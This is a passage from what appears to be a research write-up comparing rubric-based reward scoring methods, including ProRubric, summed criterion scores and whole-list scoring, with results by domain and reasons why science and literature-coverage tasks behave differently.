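| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, as in medicine, grouping the criteria or scoring the list as a whole did about as well as ProRubric. In science, those simpler changes recovered at most 3 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. In writing, where adding up the criterion scores already improved the answers, scoring the list as a whole did best in the one run that tested it.

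Part of the difference comes from what the criteria require. Many medical criteria give credit for mentioning something, which is easy to do without thinking about the patient. The science criteria more often require a derivation, and naming an item without explaining it left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. The science rubrics were also much shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria compared with 27 to 32 in the other areas, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

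Adding up criterion scores did better than ProRubric on one test, a set of research questions that reward broad coverage of the literature (with the smaller model, 62.9 against 61.1). ProRubric's answers sometimes left out minor methods that the other model listed. If a reader wants a complete list of methods, each omission matters about equally, so adding up the points is a reasonable way to score the answer.
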